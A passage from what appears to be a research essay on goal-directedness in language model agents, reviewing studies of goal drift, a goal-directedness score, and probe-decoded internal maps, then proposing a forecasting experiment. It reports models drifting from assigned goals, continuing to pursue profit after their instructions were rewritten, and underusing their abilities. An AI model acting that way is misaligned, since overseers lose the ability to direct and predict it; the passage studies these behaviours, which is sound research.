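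Nothing in the simulation implied that the goal of reducing emissions had been achieved or would always be impossible. A model that drifted from the goal therefore hadn't committed itself to it in Cohen and Levesque's sense, even if it behaved at first as though it had.

By 2026, newer models drifted much less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with emails and news articles on models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only the old GPT-4o mini drifted beyond small fluctuations over 30 steps.

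Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini after 30 steps, with a record of everything GPT-4o mini had done, including its drift. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued to drift. Models that reason at length before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version, in which GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered completely within 10 steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old shares.

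The record is part of the starting state of the model taking over, so who actually made those trades doesn't affect its next step. This result fits the internalist's view. But a forecaster who had only Qwen3's instructions would wrongly expect it to stop drifting.

Menon and colleagues also changed the goal halfway through. After the model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its original instructions to say that it should reduce emissions, without drawing its attention to the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned first. Without reasoning, Claude consistently kept pursuing profit, and so did Qwen3. They may not have noticed the new instructions, or they may have given more weight to what they had already done. The current instructions were enough to predict what the other models would do, but predicting Qwen3 and Claude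 without reasoning would have required looking at what they had been doing.

How easily a model drifts from its goal depends on the task as well as on the model. Menon and colleagues tested whether models follow their original instructions when a user asks for the opposite. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini always did. Qwen3 did so next most often, although it drifted in several other tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user. The results also varied by setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the model had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest first, most of the models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift.

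### Keeping a goal without trying hard

An agent can keep its goal and still put little effort into it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the agent's own abilities − random result)

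Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and the model would reach 18 cm if it measured as well as it can. If it reaches 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 2/3. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four tasks with three to five blocks, running each model 30 times per task. The tasks were short, and the researchers usually stopped a run after about a hundred steps. Each measurement of a block was slightly inaccurate, so a careful model would measure every block several times. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making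 full use of their abilities. Telling Gemini to "really go for it" helped a little.

One of the tests by Everitt and colleagues resembles the burglar example. The model has to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower falls down when it reaches a certain height, and the model can give up or start again. Apart from the Gemini models, those that kept rebuilding were the ones that scored highly on the main tasks. Persistence after a setback therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict it from a model's internal state. But Everitt and colleagues didn't vary what the models believed about the tower, or whether those beliefs were true, so we can't tell from this test whether knowledge would have made a model rebuild more often.

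Persistence can also be a malfunction. Some of the weaker models measured the same block again and again because they got stuck repeating themselves, so this doesn't show that they were trying hard to reach their goal.

### Comparing an agent's map with the real one

When a capable agent makes a mistake, it may have given up its goal or misjudged its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to tell which in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move one square at a time through a grid of walls and open squares to a goal square. They also trained a probe to work out from the model's internal activity what the model took each square to be, which gave them a rough map. Then they compared each move with the best moves on the real grid and on the decoded map.

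| Width of grid (squares) | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, though only barely on the largest grids. The decoded map helped explain the model's mistakes, since on average 58% of them would have been good moves if the map had been right. These mistakes resemble that of the investigator who set out for the hiding place because she was wrong about how often the thieves moved the diamond. But some mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often two are equally good.

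Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by considering several places where the model might think it and the goal were. With up to ten candidates for each, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as correct, so part of this improvement is probably automatic.

Some mistakes seem to come from training. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some grids that had no door to unlock. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with few keys and many chests, where only the chests earned a reward. In mazes with plenty of keys, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. In both cases, a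 forecaster who knew about the agent's training would have been more likely to predict the detour than one who knew only its task.

In their experiment, Arghal and colleagues showed the model the whole grid before every move. They chose this setting because language models did badly when shown only part of a grid, and they wanted to rule out poor memory as a cause. As a result, the model would have seen any change to the grid before its next move, so its information was never out of date.

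### The comparison to run

To test the rival predictors directly, we could return to the agent looking for a signed contract in forty folders. We give it an index that says which folder each document is in, and we divide the runs into groups:

- In the first group, the index updates whenever someone moves a document.
- In the second, the index is correct at the start but has stopped updating.
- In the third, someone filled in the index at random, and it happens to be right about the contract.

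The agent's instructions, its confidence and what it has read so far are the same in every group. The agent has to fetch a few other documents on the way, so in the third group it can discover that the index is unreliable. In half of the runs, we then move the contract to another folder.

Before the move, each forecaster gives probabilities for which folder the agent will open next, whether it will still be searching after ten empty folders, and whether it will return with the right contract. One forecaster reads the agent's internal activity. Another tests the agent's belief by giving copies of the agent the kinds of setback it is likely to meet and counting how many still expect to find the contract. The third learns whether the agent's belief is true, where it came from and whether the index is still updating. Nobody may change a forecast afterwards, and we score each one in bits against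 the same baseline.

Suppose that, after the move, agents with a working index open the new folder 90% of the time and the old one otherwise, while agents whose index has stopped updating do the reverse. The two groups are equally large and start in the same internal state. The first two forecasters can't tell them apart, so their best forecast gives each folder a 50% chance, which gains nothing. If they gave the old folder a 90% chance, they would lose 0.74 bits per run on average. The forecaster who knows which indexes are working gains 0.53 bits per run on average.

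The result could easily go the other way. Suppose every index worked but half of the agents were of a type that gives up after a few failures. The forecaster who knew only about the index couldn't predict which agents would keep searching, but either of the other forecasters might. We would therefore have to choose the mix of runs in advance and report results separately for each kind of change and each outcome.

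The third group tests Williamson's own claim, because before the move these agents have a true belief about the contract that isn't knowledge. He should expect that, after looking up a few other documents, they will give up on the index sooner than agents in the first group. If the forecaster who tested copies had included an unreliable index among the setbacks, she might predict how each agent would respond to one, but she wouldn't know which agents would encounter one.

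For the comparison to be fair, the forecasters would need descriptions of similar length, since anyone with the agent's complete state and all its inputs could rerun it.

None of the studies described here made this comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. Arghal and colleagues came closest by scoring the same moves against both a decoded map and the real grid. But they didn't test how long the model's beliefs would last, and they didn't move the goal while the model was on its way. Menon and colleagues changed the goal during a task, but they recorded only what the models did and wrote. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply their score to goals defined by a network's internal activity, which would put internal and external goals on the same scale.
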